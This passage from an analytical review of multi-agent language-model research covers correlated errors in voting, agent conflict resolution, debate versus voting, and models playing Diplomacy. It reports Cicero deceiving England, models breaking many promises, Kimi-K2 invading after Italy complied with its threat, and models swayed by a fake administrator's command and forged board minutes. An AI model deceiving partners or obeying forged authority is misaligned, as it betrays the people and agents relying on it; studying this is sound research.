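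*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and found a similar result by counting their actual votes. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent.

The comparison is a little harsh on voting, since weak models had as many votes as strong ones, and the best model can't be identified until the answers have been marked. But if errors were independent, 15 models that were each right 70 per cent of the time would reach 95 per cent accuracy by voting. Unless most of the 15 were much weaker than the best one, shared errors must have made the vote much less accurate.

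On 98.4 per cent of those questions, at least one model had the right answer, but counting votes could not identify it. Jha and colleagues saw the same thing when they ran one agent repeatedly on the same computer outages. Their best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found the cause at least once in 89 per cent of cases, but in a majority of its runs in only 74 per cent. The gap reached 32 percentage points with other models.

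The use of redundancy depends on whether a team can test its answers. A team can write several versions of a program and keep one that passes a set of tests, even if most of the versions are wrong. But the only way to check the diagnosis of an outage is to try a repair on a live system, which may make things worse. The team then has to rely on a vote or on a model's opinion of the answers.

Shared errors also make a model less reliable as a judge of other models' answers. Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The grader gave weaker models too much credit, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. An orchestrator that checks its workers' answers against its own will also miss the errors it shares with them.

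Letting agents talk before they vote can make the problem worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case in which one agent held a correct minority view but abandoned it after its peers criticized it. If the agents had voted without talking, the disagreement would at least have been visible.

### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make a far more optimistic claim for redundancy in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They work at Lyzr, which sells agent software. The paper's title refers to a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million. Their system splits a task into small steps and gives each step to five agents running on different companies' models. Software groups answers with similar meanings, and the system chooses the largest group. If too few agents agree, it calls more of them, up to 13. Each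 agent is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and Patel and colleagues report that the whole system makes 3.4 errors per million steps, a rate 14,700 times lower than a single agent's.

They present this as the result of tests on invoices, customer complaints and contracts. But according to the paper's appendix, the error rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", the same one that gives 5.8 per cent in the example above, so they come from a calculation that assumes independent errors. The calculation also appears to be wrong. For 13 agents that each err 5 per cent of the time, the formula gives about 1.0 error per million, and 3.4 is just the standard the system was meant to meet. Confirming such a low rate by testing would take almost 900,000 steps in a row without an error, and Patel and colleagues don't report how many they tested.

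The rule for calling more agents causes another problem. By default the system accepts an answer once 60 per cent of the agents agree, and three out of five is 60 per cent. If three agents make the same mistake, the system accepts it and never calls the other eight. With independent errors that could happen on up to about 1,160 steps per million. (In the paper's examples the system calls more agents after a 3–2 vote and even after a 4–1 vote, so it is unclear which rule it follows.)

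Shared errors weaken the claim much more. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between the errors of different companies' models at 0.08, which is low. They prove a bound for correlated errors, which is the formula given earlier with the correlation in place of c. With their numbers, the second term alone is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. That is more than a thousand times the rate they claim, and adding agents cannot reduce it.

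The bound assumes that agents fail either completely together or completely independently, which is rather extreme. If some steps are instead harder than others, with difficulty varying smoothly (a beta-binomial model), 13 agents with the same correlation would make about 1,900 errors per million. Both this figure and the bound are lower than the 50,000 per million of a single cheap agent and the 10,000 that the paper gives for GPT-4o. But the system would be roughly 12 to 26 times better than the cheap agent, not 14,700 times.

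Patel and colleagues considered this objection and concluded that the system could tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99. They seem to have reversed the formula, so that it gives the share of cases in which errors must be independent. A correlation of 0.99 would leave an error rate of 4.95 per cent, almost the same as one agent's. To reach 3.4 errors per million with 13 agents, the correlation could be no higher than about 0.00005.

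The paper also assumes that agents which fail don't tend to give the same wrong answer. If two agents both fail on a question with four options, it puts the chance that their answers match at no more than one in three, but Kim and colleagues measured 60 per cent. Patel and colleagues concede that voting cannot correct a bias that all the agents share.

Their more modest idea is to treat a split vote as a warning. In one of their cases, the agents disagreed about how serious a security problem was, which prompted a person to review it. This is a sensible use of five opinions, and it doesn't require the majority to be right. But it fails when all the agents make the same mistake, because the vote is then unanimous and there is no warning.

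## Settling conflicts between agents on the same side

Agents can also interfere with each other's work when none of them is faulty. Suppose a phone company has two agents managing the same mast, one to save energy and the other to protect download speeds. At midnight the first agent turns off a transmitter because few people are using it. The second notices that downloads have slowed and turns it back on. Without a way to settle the conflict, they could keep switching the transmitter off and on all night.

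*Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) classifies conflicts between agents on the same side and ways to resolve them. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual draft, not a standard, and expires in December 2026. It reports no experiments. Two of its four authors work at Huawei, which makes network equipment.

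### Five kinds of conflict

Janz and colleagues attribute conflict to agents' actions and describe five kinds. An agent that only measures and reports cannot directly conflict with another, but a wrong report may lead other agents to work against each other.

In a hard contradiction, no setting can satisfy both demands, as when one instruction keeps a cell's data rate below 5 megabits per second and another requires more than 8. In a soft contradiction, the demands conflict by degree. Raising a minimum bandwidth makes it harder to stay under a maximum cost, for example, but it is usually impossible to tell in advance whether both limits can be met. In an ordering conflict, two agents change the same equipment and the result depends on which goes first. In an impact-level conflict, the agents change different equipment but the effects interfere, as when one agent tilts an antenna to improve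 coverage and a power-saving feature elsewhere cancels the improvement. Finally, an agent's plan may conflict with a fixed rule or a manual setting, leaving no other agent to negotiate with.

The two agents on the mast have an ordering conflict if they control the same transmitter. If one controls the power and the other controls the antenna, they have an impact-level conflict. Janz and colleagues consider this the hardest kind because it doesn't appear in any written instruction.

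In one example, a network raises the capacity of one "slice", a share of the network reserved for a particular service. The radio software takes capacity from a neighbouring slice within a fraction of a second. The admission software lets in more users before the software that reroutes traffic has adjusted, which takes seconds or minutes. Until then, the neighbouring slice is too slow. Every program has acted correctly, and checking each request on its own would reveal nothing wrong.

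### Limits, priorities and bargains

The simplest remedy is to give the agents separate scopes, so that the energy agent may turn off some transmitters but never the last two. This prevents direct clashes, though one agent's actions can still have side effects within another's scope. Janz and colleagues advise against letting an agent and the existing control software change the same equipment as equals, which they call the hardest arrangement to coordinate. They would put the agent inside the unit that already has authority over that part of the network.

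A company can also set priorities, such as speed over saving energy until midnight and the reverse afterwards. These rules are easy to understand and audit, but if speed has strict priority, a tiny gain in speed would justify using any amount of electricity. An arbiter that looks at each case can do better, but Janz and colleagues warn that central decisions don't scale well to many agents with conflicting preferences. Cursor ran into a similar limit when finished work piled up at its integrator.

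Another method gives each option a score for each goal and picks the highest weighted total. The scores below are invented.

| Option | Speed | Energy saving | Total with equal weights | Total with 80% weight on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All transmitters on | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Half on | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| One on | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The company turns off half the transmitters with equal weights and leaves them all on with the other weights, so whoever chose the weights effectively made the decision.

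Negotiation doesn't need a common scale. The speed agent might accept slower downloads after one o'clock if the energy agent leaves everything on until then. Each can judge the offer by its own standards and keep its limits private. (Rivals can bargain in the same way, but have more reason to deceive each other.)

Janz and colleagues recommend combining several methods. Fixed limits first rule out unsafe actions, and a method suited to the type of conflict chooses among the rest. The system then tests the choice on a "digital twin", a simulation of the network. If the real network still has problems, the system restores the last settings that worked and calls an operator. Testing and recovery matter because many conflicts appear only when everything is running. The simulation helps only as far as it behaves like the real network.

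### Arguments that attack each other

Weights and priorities settle conflicts but leave little record of why one demand won. This is a problem in industries where auditors ask why engineers kept one requirement and dropped another. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with agents that argue for competing qualities of planned software, and it uses formal argumentation to decide which of their proposals to accept.

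Formal argumentation evaluates arguments by which ones attack which, not by their content. Suppose argument A is "turn off the transmitter", B is "that would slow people's downloads", and C is "nobody is downloading anything". B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C is accepted and B is rejected. A then has no accepted attacker, so A is accepted too. In 1995, P. M. Dung published the general rule that an argument is acceptable if each of its attackers is attacked by an accepted argument.

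If A and B attack each other and nothing else attacks either of them, the rule does not determine which to accept. A cautious version, called grounded semantics, accepts neither. A more permissive version, called preferred semantics, accepts A or B but not both, so something else has to choose between them.

ArgRE has five specialised agents, running on GPT-4o-mini, that argue for safety, efficiency, low energy use, security and privacy, and ethical and legal compliance. An orchestrator schedules negotiations between pairs of agents, each lasting at most three rounds. One agent proposes a requirement, the other criticises it, and the first revises it. The system then turns the record into a graph in which a critique attacks the proposal it rejects, and a revision attacks both the version it replaces and the critique it answers.

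In one case, the agents planned the perception software for a self-driving car. The safety agent wanted to allow 500 milliseconds to combine and double-check the sensor data. The efficiency agent objected that the car has to plan again every 30 milliseconds. After two revisions they agreed on a fast check within 30 milliseconds that handles at least 99 per cent of cases, a slower check of up to 500 milliseconds in the background, and a fallback.

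This is a sensible compromise, but the formal part of the example oddly leaves both the final version and the original 500-millisecond proposal standing. As with A, B and C, the third version attacked the second, which had attacked the first, so the first came back. But replacing a draft is different from refuting an objection, and an engineer who replaces version two with version three does not want version one to return. Cheng and colleagues respond that a later step merges the original into the final requirement and keeps it only as a record of where the requirement came from. They could also avoid the problem by making each new version attack all the earlier ones.

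The result also depends on a single attack, the final agreement's attack on the efficiency agent's first critique. Without it, that critique would defeat the original 500-millisecond proposal. The attack did not come from the three rules. Cheng and colleagues label it as one that a language model identified, and in their main tests a confidence threshold removed every attack of that kind.

Formal acceptability therefore guarantees only that the accepted arguments follow from the recorded attacks, not that the system recorded the right attacks or that the arguments are true. If the efficiency agent had claimed that the car plans every 3 milliseconds and no agent had objected, the system would have accepted the claim.

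### What ArgRE gained and lost

Cheng and colleagues tested ArgRE on five projects, running each three times. They compared it with their own rebuilt versions of two earlier systems, MARE and iReDev, and with a version of ArgRE that merges proposals by priority instead of using formal argumentation. For one measure, a language model judged what share of the relevant clauses in industry standards the requirements satisfied. ArgRE reached 84.7 per cent, MARE 47.6 and iReDev 47.8. But the version without argumentation reached 98.2 per cent, so argumentation can't be the reason ArgRE beat the older systems.

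Cheng and colleagues say most of the gap between their own two versions arises because ArgRE drops intermediate drafts. If only a dropped draft satisfied a clause, that clause goes unmatched. They describe this as a stricter standard and not a loss of engineering content. However, if the final requirements don't repeat what the draft said, the engineers who build the software won't see it, which seems like a loss of content to me. (With 15 paired results, the gap could also be partly chance, since p = 0.068.)

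ArgRE's main benefit was meant to be better explanations. Three raters scored how well the supporting material justified 21 requirements, on a scale from 1 to 5. ArgRE averaged 4.32 and the version without argumentation 3.07. The comparison was rather one-sided, because the raters saw ArgRE's graph and history of each decision but only a list of final requirements from the other version. The raters also agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. ArgRE could reconstruct a complete history for only 40.9 per cent of the accepted requirements on average, and for only 19.0 per cent in the case of the self-driving car, where an audit would matter most.

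None of this shows whether the requirements were right. Every system got a perfect score for correctness, so that measure could not distinguish between them, and Cheng and colleagues leave review by experts in each field to future work.

Cheng and colleagues also added a round in which agents from different pairs could attack each other's accepted proposals, which produced a conflict much like the one on the mast. The fast check needed more power than the energy agent would allow, so the two proposals attacked each other and deadlocked. The cautious rule dropped both and flagged the gap for a person. The permissive rule kept the fast check, but only because Cheng and colleagues ranked efficiency above energy. It is unclear how they did so, since they report giving the two equal weights in this project.

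### Three ways to agree on a fact

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace conflicts between language-model agents to different objectives or different knowledge. The agents on the mast have different objectives. Agents that disagree only about the facts share the objective of finding the right answer, so they can vote, debate, or talk until they reach a consensus.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (May 2026), compares these methods by varying only the teams' organisation and the agents' roles. Every team used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same tools and basic instructions. The teams estimated probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. All the events took place after the model's training data ended, and the agents could not search the web.

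The Brier score is the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| Team | How it reached an estimate | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Three stages in a fixed order | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent agents | Average of three separate estimates | 0.159 | $0.10 |
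| Command tree | An orchestrator combined three specialists' work | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | Three agents criticised each other and revised | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | Three agents revised until their estimates were within 5 points, or for three rounds | 0.181 | $0.10 |

When agents give probabilities, averaging them is the equivalent of a vote. Averaging did better than debate at less than half the cost, and better than consensus at the same cost. But no difference between two teams was statistically significant, even before correcting for the ten comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take about 500 questions to confirm that consensus is weak. No team beat the market prices, which scored 0.152.

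Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also describe three ways in which teams went wrong, and illustrate each with a single question. In the first, a correct minority gives way to criticism. On a question about the oil price, whose answer turned out to be yes, independent agents put the probability of yes at 58 per cent and the debating team put it at 12 per cent. The paper gives only the teams' final estimates for this question, so readers can't tell which debater started out right.

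The second is false confidence in a chain, which was also the earlier example of poor checking. Four agent teams gave an American football team a 50 per cent chance of beating a points spread because they had no evidence either way. The chain gave it 25 per cent, and the football team beat the spread. Still, the chain had the best overall score.

The third is settling on a midpoint. Four teams gave an actress an 83 to 87 per cent chance of receiving an award nomination, which she did receive. The consensus team started with varied estimates and converged on 35 per cent.

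Nechepurenko and Shuvalov chose these three questions because the teams disagreed most on them, so they are extreme cases. They also have a large effect on the scores. On the oil question, the squared error was 0.77 for debate and 0.18 for independent agents. Averaged over 100 questions, this difference is about 0.006, more than half of the 0.011 gap between their scores. The oil and award questions together account for about two-fifths of the gap between consensus and independent agents.

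### Debate against a plain vote

Larger tests also suggest that debate adds little to a vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave five copies of a small model the same questions from seven tests. They took a vote on the first answers, then let the agents read each other's answers and revise their own for several rounds before voting again. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single agent got 62.0 per cent right on average, two rounds of debate 69.3, and the first vote 72.4. With Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 72.1, 73.8 and 76.9. The vote's lead with Qwen came entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 per cent and debate 76. On the other six tests, the two methods were level. Debate also took more computation, because it added rounds of revision after the first answers.

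Choi and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. An agent's belief is like ten slips of paper, six with the right answer and four with wrong ones. The agent answers by drawing a slip, so it is right 60 per cent of the time. It then sees five answers from agents like itself and adds them to its slips. On average three of the five are right, which makes nine right slips out of 15, still 60 per cent. Any particular debate may raise or lower the agent's belief in the right answer, but the expected value stays the same, which makes the belief what mathematicians call a martingale.

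The proof assumes that agents count answers and don't weigh reasons. The usual argument for debate is that agents might do more than count, because they can recognise a better argument. So the theorem describes agents that influence each other without weighing reasons, and only experiments can show whether real agents do better.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of the tests, but had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange, so later rounds mostly added computation.

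Debate can also make answers less accurate. In the worst result in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a small Mistral model got 24.7 per cent of hard arithmetic questions right on its own and 20.7 per cent after debating with copies of itself. When each copy revised its own answer without seeing the others, accuracy was 48.3 per cent, with less than half the compute used for debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better than voting overall. It did worse on many individual questions, but gains on others offset those losses.

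Debate is more likely to help when the agents know different things. *PACE* tests debate against a vote over repeated answers from the same small model, with both sides using the same number of tokens. On general exam questions, debate scored 1.5 points lower, with a plausible range from 6.5 lower to 3.5 higher. On a task where each agent had different information, debate scored 7.3 points higher, but this is an upper bound because it used enough tokens for about 30 answers and the vote had only five to count. A more cautious estimate is 3.5 points, which could be chance. A gain is still plausible on such tasks, because voting can't combine facts held by different agents.

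Most of these experiments used small models, and a stronger model might be better at recognising a good argument. The forecasting results with Claude Opus 4.6 show no sign of this, but they are too noisy to rule it out.

### What each method needs

An arbiter needs authority over the agents, and they must be able to trust it to be right. A language model acting as judge may share the agents' errors, as Hu and colleagues warn. Choi and colleagues also tested debates in which a central agent combined the others' answers, and with both models these did worse on average than one agent working alone. A judge therefore helps only if it has better information or judgement than the agents it overrules.

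Weighing agents' preferences against each other requires a common scale and honest reports. If the speed agent learns that it wins whenever it calls a slowdown disastrous, it has a reason to do so every night. Markets can sometimes remove this incentive. Janz and colleagues cite a result, from a preprint still under review, that no agent gains by misstating its preferences when services depend on each other in a simple, tree-like way. The guarantee fails when the dependencies are more complex, and it covers only a single round of trading, while the agents on the mast meet every night. Negotiation doesn't need a common scale, but both agents must have something to trade and must prefer a deal to none.

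Voting works only if the agents judge independently, because a vote can't correct an error that most of them share, and only if the question has a right answer. The phone company could sensibly have five agents vote on how many people will use the mast after midnight, but not on whether energy matters more than speed. One speed agent and one energy agent would tie, and if there were two speed agents and one energy agent, speed would win only because the company had installed more agents for it.

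## Negotiating strategy in the game of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete to conquer Europe in the years before the First World War, and none of them can get far without a rival's help. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) summarise the rules in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. Each player runs one power: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain a supply centre. A power starts with three or four centres, and the number it holds determines how many armies and fleets it can keep. A player who captures 18 centres wins, and if nobody does, the game may end in a draw among the survivors.

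In each turn, the players talk in private and then submit their orders at the same time. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so an army can't push another out of a province unless a second unit supports the attack. That unit may belong to another power. For example, France might attack Munich with the support of an Italian army in a neighboring province. Italy can promise this support during the talks and then send its army to Vienna instead, and France finds out only when the orders take effect. The rules don't penalize Italy for breaking its promise. A player therefore has to judge both whether a deal is worth making and whether the other side will keep it.

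### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

Meta's Cicero, published in 2022, was the first program to play the full game, including the negotiations, about as well as good human players. It combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a planning engine, and its training relied heavily on records of human games. The engine used the board and the conversation to predict each player's orders and to choose Cicero's own. It then gave the language model the moves Cicero planned to make and the moves it would try to get the other player to make, and the language model wrote a message to fit both.

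Meta's researchers said that Cicero was largely honest because its messages matched its plans. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023). In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then told England it would help defend England against such an invasion, and reported back to Germany once England believed it.

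The two sides partly mean different things by honesty. Cicero could make a promise that matched its plan at the time, find a better move a few minutes later, and break the promise. Tying messages to plans does not prevent this. The North Sea example is harder to excuse, since Cicero had already arranged the attack when it reassured the victim. Zijlstra, a professional player quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), saw strategic innovation in how Cicero exploited the talks.

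It is also unclear how much talking helped Cicero. In a 2024 analysis, Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that it won mainly through better strategy, not good communication. Meta's other 2022 program, Diplodocus, played a version of the game without talks, in which players signal their intentions through their moves. As Germany, which usually relies on armies, it built up a navy early. Zijlstra still avoids playing the full opening because it depends too heavily on one alliance. That risk may make the signal convincing, since a player who wasn't serious about the alliance would be foolish to take it, whereas anyone can send a friendly message without risk.

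### One turn with an ordinary language model

Cicero needed special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness (software that connects a model to the game) that lets ordinary language models play without such training.

At the start of a turn, the harness describes the board in text, listing each unit's neighbouring provinces, the nearest enemy units and the nearest centres to capture. The models then exchange private or public messages. The main tests had three rounds of messages per turn.

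Next, each model writes a private summary of what the players agreed, which moves it has promised and whether it intends to make them. The model also rates every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. The instructions state that the model will not see the full conversation when it chooses its orders, so it has to write down anything it will need.

Finally, the model receives a list of legal moves and writes its orders. If it takes longer than 30 seconds or gives an invalid order, the harness tries again and, if that fails, leaves the unit where it is by default. The game engine then carries out all the orders together.

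Duffy and colleagues had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The games ended in 1925 at the latest. A model's score is the number of years it survived, counted from 1900, plus its supply centres, plus a bonus for winning early. A France that lasts until 1925 with ten centres scores 35. OpenAI's o3 came first of the 12 models listed with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. The smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, came last with 29.4. The margins of error are around three points near the top, so the order of the best six could easily change in another run.

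The instructions affected the results about as much as the choice of model did. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote them to demand attacks and discourage units from standing still, Devstral-Small's wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine. A low score may therefore mean that a model plays too passively by default rather than that it can't plan.

### Promises kept and broken

Duffy and colleagues also checked whether four of the models kept their promises over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in France's messages, and another compared them with the orders France gave immediately afterwards. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 per cent; the other two models fell in between. The table shows the share broken for each type of promise.

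| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand which promises would limit them most, and break those. A more mundane explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out. A model can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to write one particular order correctly. In the main tests the game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders, and the models had particular trouble with support orders. The count treats a failure to act as a broken promise, so it includes mistakes as well as deliberate betrayals.

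Incompetence explains the first column less well, because not attacking someone takes little skill. In that column, Kimi-K2 broke its word more than twice as often as Gemini. In one game, Kimi-K2 as France ordered Italy to pull back its armies and threatened war if it refused. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, fully complied, and France invaded anyway. But the harness gives every model standard instructions to achieve "world domination" and expand aggressively, so this is little evidence of how Kimi-K2 would behave with a different goal.

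The percentages are also rough. Three runs of GPT-4o, set to different levels of randomness, agreed on 84 per cent of a sample of 50 messages, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.5. This measures the judge's consistency but not its accuracy. The private summaries might allow a better test, because they could help separate lies, where a model wrote "I will not honour this" before breaking a promise, from mistakes, where it planned to help but got the order wrong.

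Models were also easy to manipulate. In a separate experiment, Mistral-Small played the other powers, which all began as Turkey's enemies, and Turkey had one round of talks to win them over. Lies and apologies worked more often than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey shifted the ratings more than twice as much as the best argument, honest or dishonest. Forged board minutes worked in much the same way on the AI-run shop in Project Vend.

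### When talking makes a player worse

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o1 did worse when players could negotiate, although negotiation should help a good player find allies. In games with four agents, o1 finished with 17 supply centres when the players could not talk and 10 when they could, and the number of regions it controlled fell from 37 to 18. An earlier version, o1-preview, dropped from 15 centres to 11. The other four models did as well or better with negotiation, and GPT-4o rose from 15 centres to 17.

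Yao and colleagues report that with negotiation, the success rate of o1's moves rose from 70 to 85 per cent, and that of its attacks from 44 to 83 per cent. These figures cast doubt on their view that the large number of messages disrupted o1's reasoning, because a confused player would presumably give worse orders.

Perhaps o1 was too peaceful. Its messages favoured peace over conflict by about nine to one, by far the highest ratio of the six models, and other players accepted its proposals most often. A player that makes many friends has fewer neighbours it is willing to attack. Duffy and colleagues saw signs of this in o3, which stayed on good terms with other powers even as its army grew. Without talks, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but with talks it led by only 0.65, which could easily be chance. Neither study tested this explanation directly. One test would be to tell o1 to keep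 negotiating but ignore its friendships when choosing orders.

Human players seem to gain from talking. Li and colleagues used a small model to label eight tactics in players' messages from about 4,000 games between people, including discussing moves, building rapport, giving reasons and apologising. Players who used any of the eight in a given year tended to gain more centres that year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation with gains, at 0.24, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. The tactics may not have caused the gains, since a player who is about to capture a centre has more moves to discuss. Eventual winners used more of the tactics than losers with the same number of centres, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

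Li and colleagues then had three small models write messages in situations taken from 1,000 of these human negotiations. The models' messages differed clearly from those people wrote, and all three models had trouble with reassurance and with expressing personal thoughts. A version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 differed most. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who went on to gain centres made all three sound more human. But the models did not play the game, so nobody knows whether sounding more human would have won them more centres.

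### What a reasonable deal looks like

None of these measures shows whether a model made a good bargain. Judging a bargain requires knowing what each side could have had without a deal.

Suppose two players can divide 10 points if they agree. If they don't, the first gets 2 and the second gets nothing. In 1950, John Nash proposed that they should choose the division that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

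Here u₁ and u₂ are what the players get from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one. If the first player receives x, the product is (x − 2)(10 − x). This is largest at x = 6, where it equals 4 × 4 = 16. An even split gives 3 × 5 = 15. So the first player gets 6 and the second gets 4. Each gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the 8 points the deal adds.

Nash derived the formula as the only one that satisfies four conditions. No other possible agreement should make one player better off without making the other worse off. Two players in identical positions should gain the same amount. The result should not change if one player measures its gains on a different scale, or if someone removes options the players would not have chosen.

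The 2 points let the first player credibly threaten to walk away. In Diplomacy, a power can demand more from one possible ally when it has another, and it can also gain by pretending to have another.

Ariel Rubinstein reached a similar answer in 1982 by modelling the haggling itself. Two players take turns proposing how to split a prize of 10, and each round of delay reduces its value to them by, say, a tenth. Neither has an outside alternative. Let x be the share a player expects when it proposes. The other player could refuse and propose a round later, which is worth 0.9x to it now, so it will accept 0.9x and nothing less. The two shares must add up to 10, so x + 0.9x = 10, which gives the first proposer 5.26 and the other player 4.74. The faster the offers follow each other, the less value is lost to each delay and the closer the result comes to an even split, which is also Nash's answer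 when neither side has an alternative.

Both theories assume that the players carry out what they agree. In Diplomacy players can break a deal, so it also has to be worth keeping. If an alliance brings Germany half a centre a year and a surprise attack on its ally would bring three at once, the alliance is better only if Germany expects it to last more than six years. The harness gives models the year in which the game will end, so by the last turn an alliance offers no future gains.

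### Testing models against the theory

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) gave models bargaining problems with known best answers. They drew on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a good result.

In the basic version of one task, two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. The first agent gets 2 points per unit of A and 1 per unit of B, and the second gets 1 per unit of A and 2 per unit of B. An even split gives each agent 150 points, for a total of 300. Both do better if the first takes all of A and the second takes all of B, which gives each 200 points, for a total of 400.

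Two Llama models bargained 30 times under each of three conditions. They talked freely, had to make offers in a fixed format, or used that format while a program sent back any message that broke the rules. The table gives the average value of the deals they reached, as a share of the best possible total.

| Model | Free talk | Fixed format | Format and checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
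| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

With free talk, both models did about as well as an even split, which is worth 75 per cent in the basic version. The splits were not always even, and one pair gave one agent 60 units of A and 40 of B. If that agent preferred A, the deal was worth 320 points in the basic version, and the pair had made the right kind of trade but should have traded much more. However, the instructions for free talk only asked for a division both sides found acceptable, and an even split meets that standard.

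The study measured total value but not how the agents shared it, so it can't show whether an agent with a better alternative gets more, which is the main prediction of Nash's theory.

A second task was a sealed auction in which three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. It is best to bid exactly what the item is worth to you in such an auction, because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bid was 90 only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

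Albayaydh and Zhao regard this as their sharpest finding and warn that changing the model behind an agent could quietly change how it bargains. The warning is fair, but the inaccurate bids did no harm here because any bid above 65 wins at a price of 65. An agent that bids 75 pays the same as one that bids 90. The smaller model was imprecise, but the results don't show that it was trying to manipulate the auction. Both models are small and come from the same company.

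### Knowing whom to trust

In Diplomacy, players meet the same rivals turn after turn, so they can learn who keeps their word. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such knowledge. In their system, TASMAN, five agents negotiate over a project with five open questions, such as its budget and location. A proposal passes if four of the five accept it. One agent is secretly a saboteur whose goal is to prevent any agreement. The same five agents play 20 games in a row, each about a new project.

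After each game, every agent gives each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1. Only these scores carry over to the next game. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of setting them. The agent could choose its own criteria or follow a fixed list. Or it could count good and bad acts and leave the arithmetic to a formula, which in its simplest form is

trust = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

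An agent with six good acts and two bad ones scores 7/10, for example, and an agent with no record starts at 1/2. TASMAN's version also gives less weight to older games.

The agents were good at spotting the saboteur. By the fifth game, they gave it the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments, depending on the model and method. Yet simply showing agents their scores did not significantly increase the number of agreements. Between 47 and 64.5 per cent of games ended without a deal, although every game had a possible deal that all four honest agents could have accepted and passed without the saboteur.

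The agents' private reasoning suggests two causes. Some trusted the proposer but voted no because they hoped for a better offer later. Others voted no because they expected the saboteur to vote no and the proposal to fail anyway. This was a mistake, since the saboteur's vote alone could not defeat the proposal, and their own vote added a second against it.

Sarker and colleagues then took the scores agents had already formed and added instructions on how to use them when proposing and voting. In one of two settings, the agreement rate for Grok-4.1-Fast rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points. The agents knew no more than before, so they must not have been using everything they knew. When the scores were random or all fixed at 0.5, the instructions gave no significant gain over having no trust system, so the information in the scores mattered too.

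The largest gain slightly overstates the benefit of the instructions. In that case, showing Grok its scores without instructions had lowered the agreement rate from 45.5 per cent to 35.5, and adding the instructions raised it to 66.0, which was 20.5 points higher than with no trust system. In the other setting, Grok's gains were between 3.5 and 8 points and could have been chance, and the instructions made no clear difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini already reached agreement in about 95 per cent of games without trust scores, so they had little room to improve.

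### Deals with consequences

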